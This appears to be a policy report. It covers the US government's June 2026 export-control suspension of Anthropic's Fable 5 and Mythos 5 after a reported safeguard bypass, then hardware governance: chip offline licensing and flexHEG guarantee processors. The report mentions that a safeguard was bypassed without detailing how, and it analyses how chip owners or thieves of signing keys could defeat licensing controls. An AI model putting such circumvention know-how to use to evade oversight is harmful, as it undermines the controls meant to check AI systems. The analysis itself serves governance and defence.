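On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off all of them. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*.

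### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 went on general sale on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way to bypass a safeguard. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

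At 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday, according to Anthropic's side, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic kept them running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing the models to any country or any "foreign person", News Times (2026) reported. In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered visa holders in Anthropic's own offices. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

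In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to be sure of complying with the order. Its other models remained available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the latest in its Opus line.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The models then came back in stages:

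| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Selected organisations | On general sale |
| 12 June | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone | On general sale |
| 26 June | Still suspended | Approved for over 100 US organisations | On general sale |
| 1 July | Back on general sale | US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting | On general sale |

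### A private letter with the force of a rule

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had used these letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other department had formally reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that none had to (S&P Global 2026).

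The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this second ground some factual basis, but found no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

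The order was also the first to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item. Even the unenforced diffusion rule covered only model weights. Commerce had also never treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, and BIS's long-standing position on remote computing suggested that such use was not an export.

The legal argument is mostly about what it means to "release" technology. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. The Commerce Department could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds that the same regulations exempt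 compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them with a lot of work.

Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that might include answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. This theory would support a ban on dangerous answers. To ban all answers, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

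Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so customers got the model back without a ruling.

### Why the order depended on nationality

Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital's security team could not. The law professor Théodore Christakis made this criticism in *The Anthropic episode*, but he did not think the US government was targeting its allies. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. When Anthropic refused, the government had no obvious power to order a recall.

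Christakis compares export controls with two alternatives. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared national emergency and a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Export controls were available immediately, but they apply to foreigners. In the 1990s, the government similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it at home.

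This explanation fits the sequence of events, and if it is correct, officials got roughly what they had asked for at 1 p.m. Foreign customers had lost the model whether or not it is correct, so it gave them little comfort.

### A serious flaw or a minor one?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the administration's account the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a serious bypass and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan reports that officials told Politico the order was a last resort after hours of requests. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

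Some people outside the administration agreed. According to the law firm Steptoe, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the security researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had brought the suspension on itself by presenting its product as a kind of weapon.

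The government's trust in Anthropic was already low. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials had approved 111 organisations for Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use its models. Sacks denied that the dispute was linked to the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

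Anthropic did not deny the bypass, but called it narrow and minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match the results in Amazon's report. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, matched Fable on one of those results.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but others agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Dozens of other practitioners saw no unique hacking ability in the reported bypasses, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Christakis noted a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document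 that had caused the alarm misleading.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. Those models may be less capable overall, but that comparison may not apply to this bypass, which could leave Fable's most dangerous abilities locked. Officials may still have worried that worse bypasses would follow, and on 12 June they did not have Anthropic's full test results. Evidence that has come out since favours Anthropic on how serious the flaw was, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have paused the model for a few days while everyone checked.

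The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that talks had gone on for hours early on Friday. Anthropic's source said the deadline came with no details of the threat, and the company said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the product customers got back was slightly more restricted than before. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

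Anthropic also promised to give government testers access to any future model that significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, and to its safeguards, before a broad release. The company will tell the government promptly about significant bypasses of its safeguards and share its fixes for independent testing. It promised staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

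Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft system for scoring bypasses. The draft has four criteria: how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily they could find it. In June, companies and governments had no shared scale like this. Anthropic proposed it mainly as a guide for developers, but a government could also use it to decide when a flaw calls for a warning, a partial restriction or a full suspension.

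Subscribers on most paid plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits to use it. This limit was probably meant to manage demand, and Anthropic did not present it as a government condition. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow as quickly as possible.

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to revise the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary process for new models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that, until Congress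 acts, American developers can lose their flagship products with little warning.

Anthropic may also have struggled to tell what would end the suspension. Sacks said that the company had to fix the bypass. On the first night, an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Press reports said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. A supplier using a suspension to enforce an agreement would need to state one condition and keep to it.

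### Cutting off people, restoring organisations

Lutnick's order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad, so to keep serving the United States, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each person using each account. If the order had depended only on location, extending Anthropic's regional blocks might have been enough.

Passport checks at sign-up would not have been enough, because many people use a model through their employer's software and have no account with the developer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company could break the rules if its internal tools automatically passed a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. Anthropic would therefore have depended on thousands of business customers to check their staff and report the results accurately.

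The order also applied to the people best placed to repair the safeguard, so Anthropic could have lost the help of a substantial part of its staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that the ban locked out most of the laboratories' engineers. That overstates the effect, because the order did not cover citizens and permanent residents born abroad.

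The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by naming approved organisations, which could use Mythos 5 and share it with their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff got access too. The list included over 100 companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce could have started with a list of the organisations it distrusted.

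Several weeks before the order, the US government had already asked Anthropic to withdraw Mythos from a single customer, a global telecommunications company, and Anthropic quickly did so, a source told Herrera and Nolan. News reports identified the company as South Korea's SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

A narrower order would have been easier to evade, though. People were already using false accounts to get around Anthropic's regional blocks, and a ban on foreigners alone would have given many more people a reason to hide who they were. Anthropic disabled the models on its own servers, which left no access for anyone to abuse but also cut off every legitimate user.

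### Falling back on Opus 4.8

Customers lost access to Fable 5 after using it for only three days. Most could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had probably been using the week before. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find any software that still called the suspended models and to check whether their contracts, data rules and testing requirements allowed a substitute. Companies whose systems switched automatically to the newest model probably had the most to repair.

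Because of its timing, the disruption is a poor guide to the effects of a later suspension. A model that has been on sale for a year may be built into thousands of products, and its predecessor may no longer be available. A supplier that wanted to be able to cut access only partially would have to keep older models running and encourage customers to test their systems on them.

Security teams lost more than most users because Mythos 5 was much better at finding software flaws than any alternative they had. Teams at the US organisations approved on 26 June waited two weeks to regain access, and those abroad waited longer. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. They could still use Anthropic's other, less capable models, but they had no say in when Fable 5 would return.

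### Foreign customers and the risk of being unplugged

European politicians of very different views drew the same conclusion. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI had become infrastructure like electricity, and that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan reported that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a "wake-up call". Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman, said the order illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty.

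Competitors used the suspension in their marketing. On 13 June, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described the suspension as an opening for Chinese companies. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier ability without the risk of export controls.

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order and say that the resulting loss of trust will be hard to repair. The companies must have started building their models before the order, so it more plausibly affected how they sold them. The same article reports that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the suspension, and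 the figures don't show how much, if anything, the order added.

European governments had also begun moving away from American technology before June. Fortune (2026) reported, for example, that the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with the French service Qwant, and that France, Germany and the Netherlands had moved some public bodies off Microsoft. It also noted that France's Mistral was Europe's only frontier AI company and that its models lagged behind American ones.

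Businesses seem to have reacted less than politicians. In July, the ifo Institute, an economic research centre, surveyed 5,600 German firms. The overwhelming majority depended on American digital infrastructure, but most did not see the risk as urgent and many had no plans to reduce it, according to European Cloud (2026). Experts interviewed for Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* expected many companies to resist a fully European system if it cost more or worked less well. The survey took place within weeks of the suspension, so it can't show what firms will do when their contracts come up for renewal.

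### Did rival models make the order unsustainable?

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain because customers could get similar abilities elsewhere. The government left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, that model had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so more often. In Cody's view, the order did little for security, gave OpenAI an advantage and took a good tool away from American defenders.

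Cody also argues that controls work on chips, which are heavy and come from a few factories, but not on models, which are files anyone can send in seconds. That is true of published weights, but Fable 5's weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, and Anthropic shut off access in under five hours. The availability of GPT-5.5 is a stronger objection than the ease of copying a file.

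The official's claim that other models fell short of Mythos was a partial reply, since succeeding more often at an attack is a real difference. Two weeks later, the administration also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, gave a more general reply in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He agreed that strict controls push buyers towards alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. But he argued that loose controls let technology leak to China and Russia, and he thought leaks mattered more now that the United States had a capable rival. He saw no good solution beyond innovating faster.

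Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and promised more testing, so the reversal alone does not prove Cody right. Officials could say the suspension worked. It put pressure on an American company that was losing sales every day and could retrain a classifier within two weeks. A foreign government in a treaty dispute would have had less reason to hurry, because Opus 4.8 was still running and GPT-5.5 was on sale.

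## Chips that need a renewed licence: offline licensing and its commercial precedents

Under offline licensing, a chip would work fully only while it held an unexpired licence, so the issuer could reduce the computing power available to a customer who already had the hardware. Chip makers have sold products that work partly like this, with mixed results. Since 2024, researchers have published several designs for offline licensing of AI chips.

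### Intel charges to unlock its processors

Intel offered a service called On Demand for the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon, its server processors. Some of these processors contained extra circuits that sped up particular jobs, such as moving data, but stayed disabled until the customer paid. Customers could pay once to unlock a feature permanently, or pay by usage through companies such as HPE and Lenovo.

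Intel seems to have dropped its On Demand service. It archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 and 600-series processors do not have it. Both outlets infer the service's end from these changes and cite no announcement by Intel.

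Customers disliked paying extra for circuits inside a processor they had already bought. Intel had drawn the same reaction about 15 years earlier, when it sold codes that unlocked features of a single processor model. TechRadar describes that scheme as widely panned and quickly discontinued.

Intel's On Demand appears to have failed commercially, but that is little evidence about whether licensing works technically. It was also much less restrictive than the licensing proposed for AI chips. Intel could not later withdraw a permanent unlock, and a customer who bought no extras still had a working processor. Buyers who resented paying to unlock an accelerator would probably object more to a licence that controlled the whole chip.

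### Two Nvidia limits

Nvidia's virtual GPU software is a closer precedent. It lets several virtual machines share one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that also does most AI computing. Customers need a licence for it. NVIDIA's documentation describes what happens when a machine starts without one and the limits are enforced through software:

| Time since starting | Images per second | General computing, including AI |
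|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | No cap | Full speed |
| From 20 minutes | 15 | Slowed |
| From 24 hours | 3 | Disabled |

The restrictions end when the customer acquires a licence, according to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*. The reduction is graded, and the customer can reverse it at any time. It follows a published timetable, so nobody at Nvidia has to decide how severe to be. Most customers are presumably businesses that want support and updates, and they have little reason to try to bypass the software.

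Nvidia's mining limiter met more resistance. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half its normal speed, so that more cards would reach gamers. Miners had recovered about 70% of full speed on limited cards by August 2021, and all of it by May 2022. It therefore took about 15 months to remove the limit completely, even though owners physically held the cards and could make money by removing it.

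Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, expected licensing to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining restrictions, because a licensed chip could stop working altogether when its licence expired. Nvidia's limiter had to detect cryptocurrency mining and leave games alone. But a government or large company trying to bypass the licensing to train AI models would have far more money and expertise than most cryptocurrency miners.

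### An invitation from the export control agency

BIS encouraged work on these designs in October 2023, when it tightened its rules on AI chips and asked for technical proposals for limiting the training of large, potentially dangerous models. Chips with such limits could be exempt from some of the controls.

Two American research organisations published long studies the following January. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed "operating licenses" that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically, much as companies license software. Ten days later, RAND published a report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. According to its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they examined which export policies these mechanisms could support, what threats they might face and how to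 protect them. In April, Petrie published a more detailed design, meant to be as simple as possible.

The original purpose of offline licensing was mainly to stop smuggling. A chip smuggled into a banned country would soon stop working, unless the smuggler could deceive the licensing authority into renewing its licence. With this safeguard, governments might allow sales to places they now consider too risky. The same mechanism would let an authority reduce supply to a customer that bought its chips legally but later broke an agreement.

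### How the licence works

Petrie's design relies on digital signatures. The regulator signs each licence with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip stores a matching public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to produce one. The process then runs as follows:

1. The regulator signs a small file that names one chip, allows it a certain number of clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work) and carries a licence number.
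2. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is meant for that chip, and that its number is higher than that of any licence already used.
3. The chip records the licence as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error and does no more computing until it receives one.

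Petrie's example is a licence for 10^15 clock cycles. A licence could use other units, but clock cycles roughly measure time in use, which is easy to write into a regulation, and every AI chip can count them.

None of this requires a permanent internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could send a list of chips to the regulator by email and load the licences by hand. Petrie thought the regulator should decide who gets a licence, because a chip maker might approve one to avoid bad publicity. The chip maker could still distribute licences through its existing servers.

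RAND's version differs mainly in what happens when the licence runs out. Ansari reports that an unlicensed chip would fall to 1% of its performance, so it would still respond but be of little use for AI work. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, data transfers and power use, and RAND suggested adding a maximum set by the licence.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a proposed "pause button" that would let governments halt dangerous AI training worldwide. A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a budget of arithmetic operations, and users would apply for more when it ran out. Renewals could be automatic in normal times, but the authority would refuse them if, for example, someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country or export rules had changed.

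| | Petrie (2024) | RAND (2024) | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip counts | Clock cycles | Several measures of use | Arithmetic operations |
| Without a valid licence | Stops | Falls to 1% of performance | Stops or slows severely |
| Main purpose | Export controls | Export controls | Halting large training runs |

A budget of operations is closer to what the "pause button" is meant to limit, because treaties and laws define large training runs by their number of operations. But a chip's own count does not show how many other chips are working on the same model. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this problem for limits on individual chips and say someone would have to check use across whole systems.

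### What the chips would need

Petrie's design would be firmware, which is software that is stored on a device and controls its hardware. It depends on three security features. The chip must run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. It must block a return to older versions, since those would not require a licence. It also needs a small memory to record used licences and the chip's identity, and this memory must keep its contents without power and be difficult for the owner to alter.

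Nvidia's product description for a version of the H100 mentions signed firmware and protection against reverting to older versions. Petrie inferred from this that the chip also has the protected memory, but did not know how much of it was free. There might be room for only tens or hundreds of entries. If so, each licence would have to last longer so that the chip did not run out of space during its working life. Alternatively, the chip could request fresh approval every time it starts, which needs less memory but makes the system more complicated.

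RAND started from the same chip and from existing counters. Ansari considers reusing these counters the cheapest approach but also the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia designed them to find faults in programs. Ansari recommends it only for the near term, within one country and with cooperative companies.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a firmware version and a hardware version of offline licensing. They rate the firmware version as easy to introduce on existing chips but low in resistance to tampering, while the hardware version would resist tampering better but take longer to build. They cite Intel On Demand as a precedent for switching functions on remotely. In April 2026, five months after Intel had archived the On Demand software, Ansari likewise called On Demand "commercially viable" when describing RAND's design.

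### Estimates of "within a year"

In 2024, Petrie estimated that chip makers could build a basic demonstration of offline licensing in three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, within 12 months they could put licensing firmware on new chips and on chips already sold. These estimates were rough because chip makers do not publish the internal details needed to make them more precise.

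The 2025 "pause button" paper also gives an estimate of "within a year", but it takes that figure from Petrie, so it is not independent evidence. The more cautious estimate that Ansari repeats, 18 months to four years, comes from CNAS, which saw tamper protection as the main technical challenge.

Petrie's one-year estimate ran out in April 2025, and CNAS's shorter estimate ran out a few months later. No maker of AI chips appears to sell one that stops or slows down without a renewed licence. In April 2026, Ansari cited earlier work that found no functional prototypes of on-chip controls. Researchers have built related parts on a small scale. *WADJET* (2026), published in November, presents a hardware gate that authorises whole jobs before a small accelerator runs them. The accelerator is on a reprogrammable chip and is very different from the hardware used to train frontier models.

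The engineers' estimates assumed that chip makers would do the work, which nothing has forced them to do, so the missed dates do not show that the engineers were wrong. Petrie hoped that companies would add licensing to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. But since January 2026, Nvidia has been able to seek approval for H200 sales to China without adding licensing to the chip.

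### Reaching chips already sold

Of the four methods, only offline licensing could reduce the use of chips in the customer's own building. But owners of chips sold without it would have to install new firmware, and those who expected restrictions would have good reason not to.

Petrie suggested that governments could require the update by law where they have the power. Elsewhere, they could make it a condition of favourable treatment for the owner's next purchases, and the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives work best on customers who want more chips, and a country that already had enough could decline. Regulators could check who had complied by having each chip produce a signed report of its firmware version.

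Some older chips would lack the security features, and no update could add them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that hardware takes years to design and make, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace old ones. The paper cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, chips without licensing would soon be a small part of the world's supply, but a country that held many of them could keep using them until they wore out.

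Once an owner accepted the licensing firmware, the protection that prevents tampering would also stop them from going back to the earlier version, even if the agreement that required licensing collapsed. Only the manufacturer could remove the requirement, by signing and releasing new firmware without it. Before letting anyone update its chips, a government would therefore want to settle what happens to them when the agreement ends.

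### How finely and how quickly an issuer could cut

A new licence restores the chip to full use. The owner still has the hardware connected and powered, so nobody has to wait for a delivery or build anything. In that respect, withholding a licence is as easy to reverse as suspending a cloud account, and much easier to reverse than reducing a quota.

The published designs are less suited to small reductions. Petrie wanted to "either enable or disable chips" and left finer control to later versions. RAND's 1% is a single large step. But because each licence covers one chip, the issuer could renew some and refuse others. In Petrie's example, an inspection finds chips missing and the regulator stops issuing licences for those chips only. If an AI system turned out to have very dangerous abilities, the regulator could hold back licences more widely.

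A refusal to renew a licence takes effect only when the current one expires, so a customer with a month left would keep that month. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that offline licensing does not imply an ability to shut chips down at will, and does not advocate such an ability. This predictability is valuable to buyers who fear a remote shut-off. However, the supplier would have to choose the length of its licences before any dispute, and a longer licence would give the customer more security but delay any penalty.

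Customers could lengthen the delay by saving licences. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more, a regulator could demand proof that a chip had used its earlier ones. However, an owner who saves a few licences may only be preparing for an interruption, and the firmware design would allow the chip to store several for that reason. An agreement would have to set the largest acceptable reserve.

### Owners who can open the chip

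The main weakness of the firmware design is that the customer has physical possession of the chip. Petrie accepts that the design would be open to physical attack, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. An owner would have to unlock chips in large numbers to make much difference to frontier AI.

CNAS says that the security features in commercial chips are generally not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Its January 2024 report therefore proposed introducing licensing in stages. Early firmware versions would serve as an extra precaution for exports that were going ahead anyway. Later chips would show lasting signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Still later generations would resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary.

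These stages suit different kinds of dispute. A state that has filed its reports late but still admits inspectors has a lot to lose if they find altered chips, so signs of tampering could be enough to deter it. A state that has thrown the inspectors out has already accepted the consequences of an open breach, so the licence would restrict it only until it defeated the hardware's protections. Ansari argues that the right standard for treaties is evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because absolute protection is not achievable. Licensing is therefore more useful against milder breaches than against an open one.

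Petrie's 2025 design aims to make the hardware much harder to defeat by spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block would check licences independently and control a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as directing data. To get around the licensing, an owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

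Each block would also produce a random number and accept only a licence signed for that number, which prevents anyone from using a licence twice. Petrie estimates the chance that a new number would match an earlier one at about 1 in 10^25, after five years of licensing a million chips twice a day. (The inputs in the paper actually give a chance about ten times smaller.)

The paper aims to protect groups of more than 10,000 chips against a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion. Petrie does not promise to stop a government that openly tries to unlock its chips. That is a more ambitious goal, because governments may take part in designing and making chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. Petrie recommends putting several different types of block in each chip, so that one unexpected weakness would not unlock everything.

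### Stolen keys and failed renewals

Anyone who stole the issuer's private key could produce unlimited valid licences without touching the hardware. Petrie considers this risk in both papers. The main remedy is to require each licence to be signed by several independent bodies, such as two-thirds of an approved group of regulators. This would also stop a single government from issuing licences alone. In the 2025 paper, Petrie adds that different batches of chips should use different keys to limit the damage from one theft.

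Batches matter more in the later design because the public key would be part of the chip's circuits. Nobody could change it, by accident or on purpose, so the issuer couldn't replace it after a theft. The firmware design stores the public key in firmware, so an update could replace it. But that design depends on a second secret, the key the chip maker uses to sign its firmware. Someone who stole that key, or an employee who misused it, could make altered firmware look genuine.

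Losing a key could be as serious as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, no one could issue another licence and the chips would stop working permanently. Losing the key is the only failure that would make a reversible restriction permanent, and it would affect every customer whose chips depended on that key, including those in the supplier's own country. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

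Ordinary faults are more likely. A broken connection between the chips and the licence issuer would stop renewals for customers who had done nothing wrong. Petrie suggests making licences valid for several days and planning other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. A fault in the security blocks could also prevent legitimate use, although chip makers already manage that risk for the many other components on a chip.

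A power cut would cause more trouble. In the firmware design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence, but it can start again if it has another one stored. In the 2025 design, the allowance returns to zero when the chip is switched off, and each new licence has to match a new random number, which makes saving licences much harder. A data centre recovering from a power cut would probably have to reach the issuer before its chips could do any work. If a hospital relied on that data centre, its service would depend on the issuer being available that day, even if the hospital's government had never broken an agreement.

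## Chips that enforce agreed rules: flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Under the licences described so far, a chip either runs or stops, whatever the work. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would let a chip accept some work and refuse other work, under rules agreed by several states. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), developed the original concept. Two documents set it out in August 2024: a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), and an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

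ARIA then commissioned three papers, which came out in June 2025 and left out some of the original ambitions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers agreements between states.

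### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". Data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, so it could keep records and block work that broke the rules. A rule might forbid training a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety tests. The rules would be part of the processor's firmware, so the parties could change them without replacing hardware. States could instead use the processor only to report on a chip's work, not to block it.

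To apply a rule, the guarantee processor needs information about what the chip is doing. In the version that Petrie and Aarne most want to develop, the developer's software declares each operation as the chip performs it. The processor checks these declarations by repeating a random sample of the calculations. It could then confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the model's design.

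The processors would also pass records to one another, which addresses the problem that Al Ramiah and colleagues found with limits on individual chips. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 reported by B and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. Petrie and Aarne propose that each processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. A would then record 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in all. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes.

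Such rules can cover only what shows up in the computation. A chip cannot detect whether a user is searching for security flaws to repair them or to exploit them, so Petrie and colleagues would leave some kinds of misuse to inspectors and intelligence agencies.

### Who signs a new rule

A chip would accept new firmware only if several parties had digitally signed it, so that no state could change the rules alone. In the simplest arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, these parties are major states or groups of states, and all of them must sign. Each update expires after a limited time, perhaps three months, and the chip then stops working until its owner installs a newer one. If the parties can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the old one.

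Requiring unanimous approval protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but it also lets any approver block a rule the others consider urgent. The approver most willing to take risks therefore decides how quickly the rules tighten. Smaller states might have to share a single signature.

The alternative is a vote in which k of n signatures are enough. A state can then block a change by itself only if it holds this many votes:

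n − k + 1

With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a state needs four votes to block a rule, because the remaining six cannot reach seven. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, the total votes minus the threshold, which is one too few. A state with fewer than four votes needs allies to block a rule. Aarne and Petrie warn that the others could pass a rule that formally binds everyone but throttles a type of chip or model used mainly in that state.

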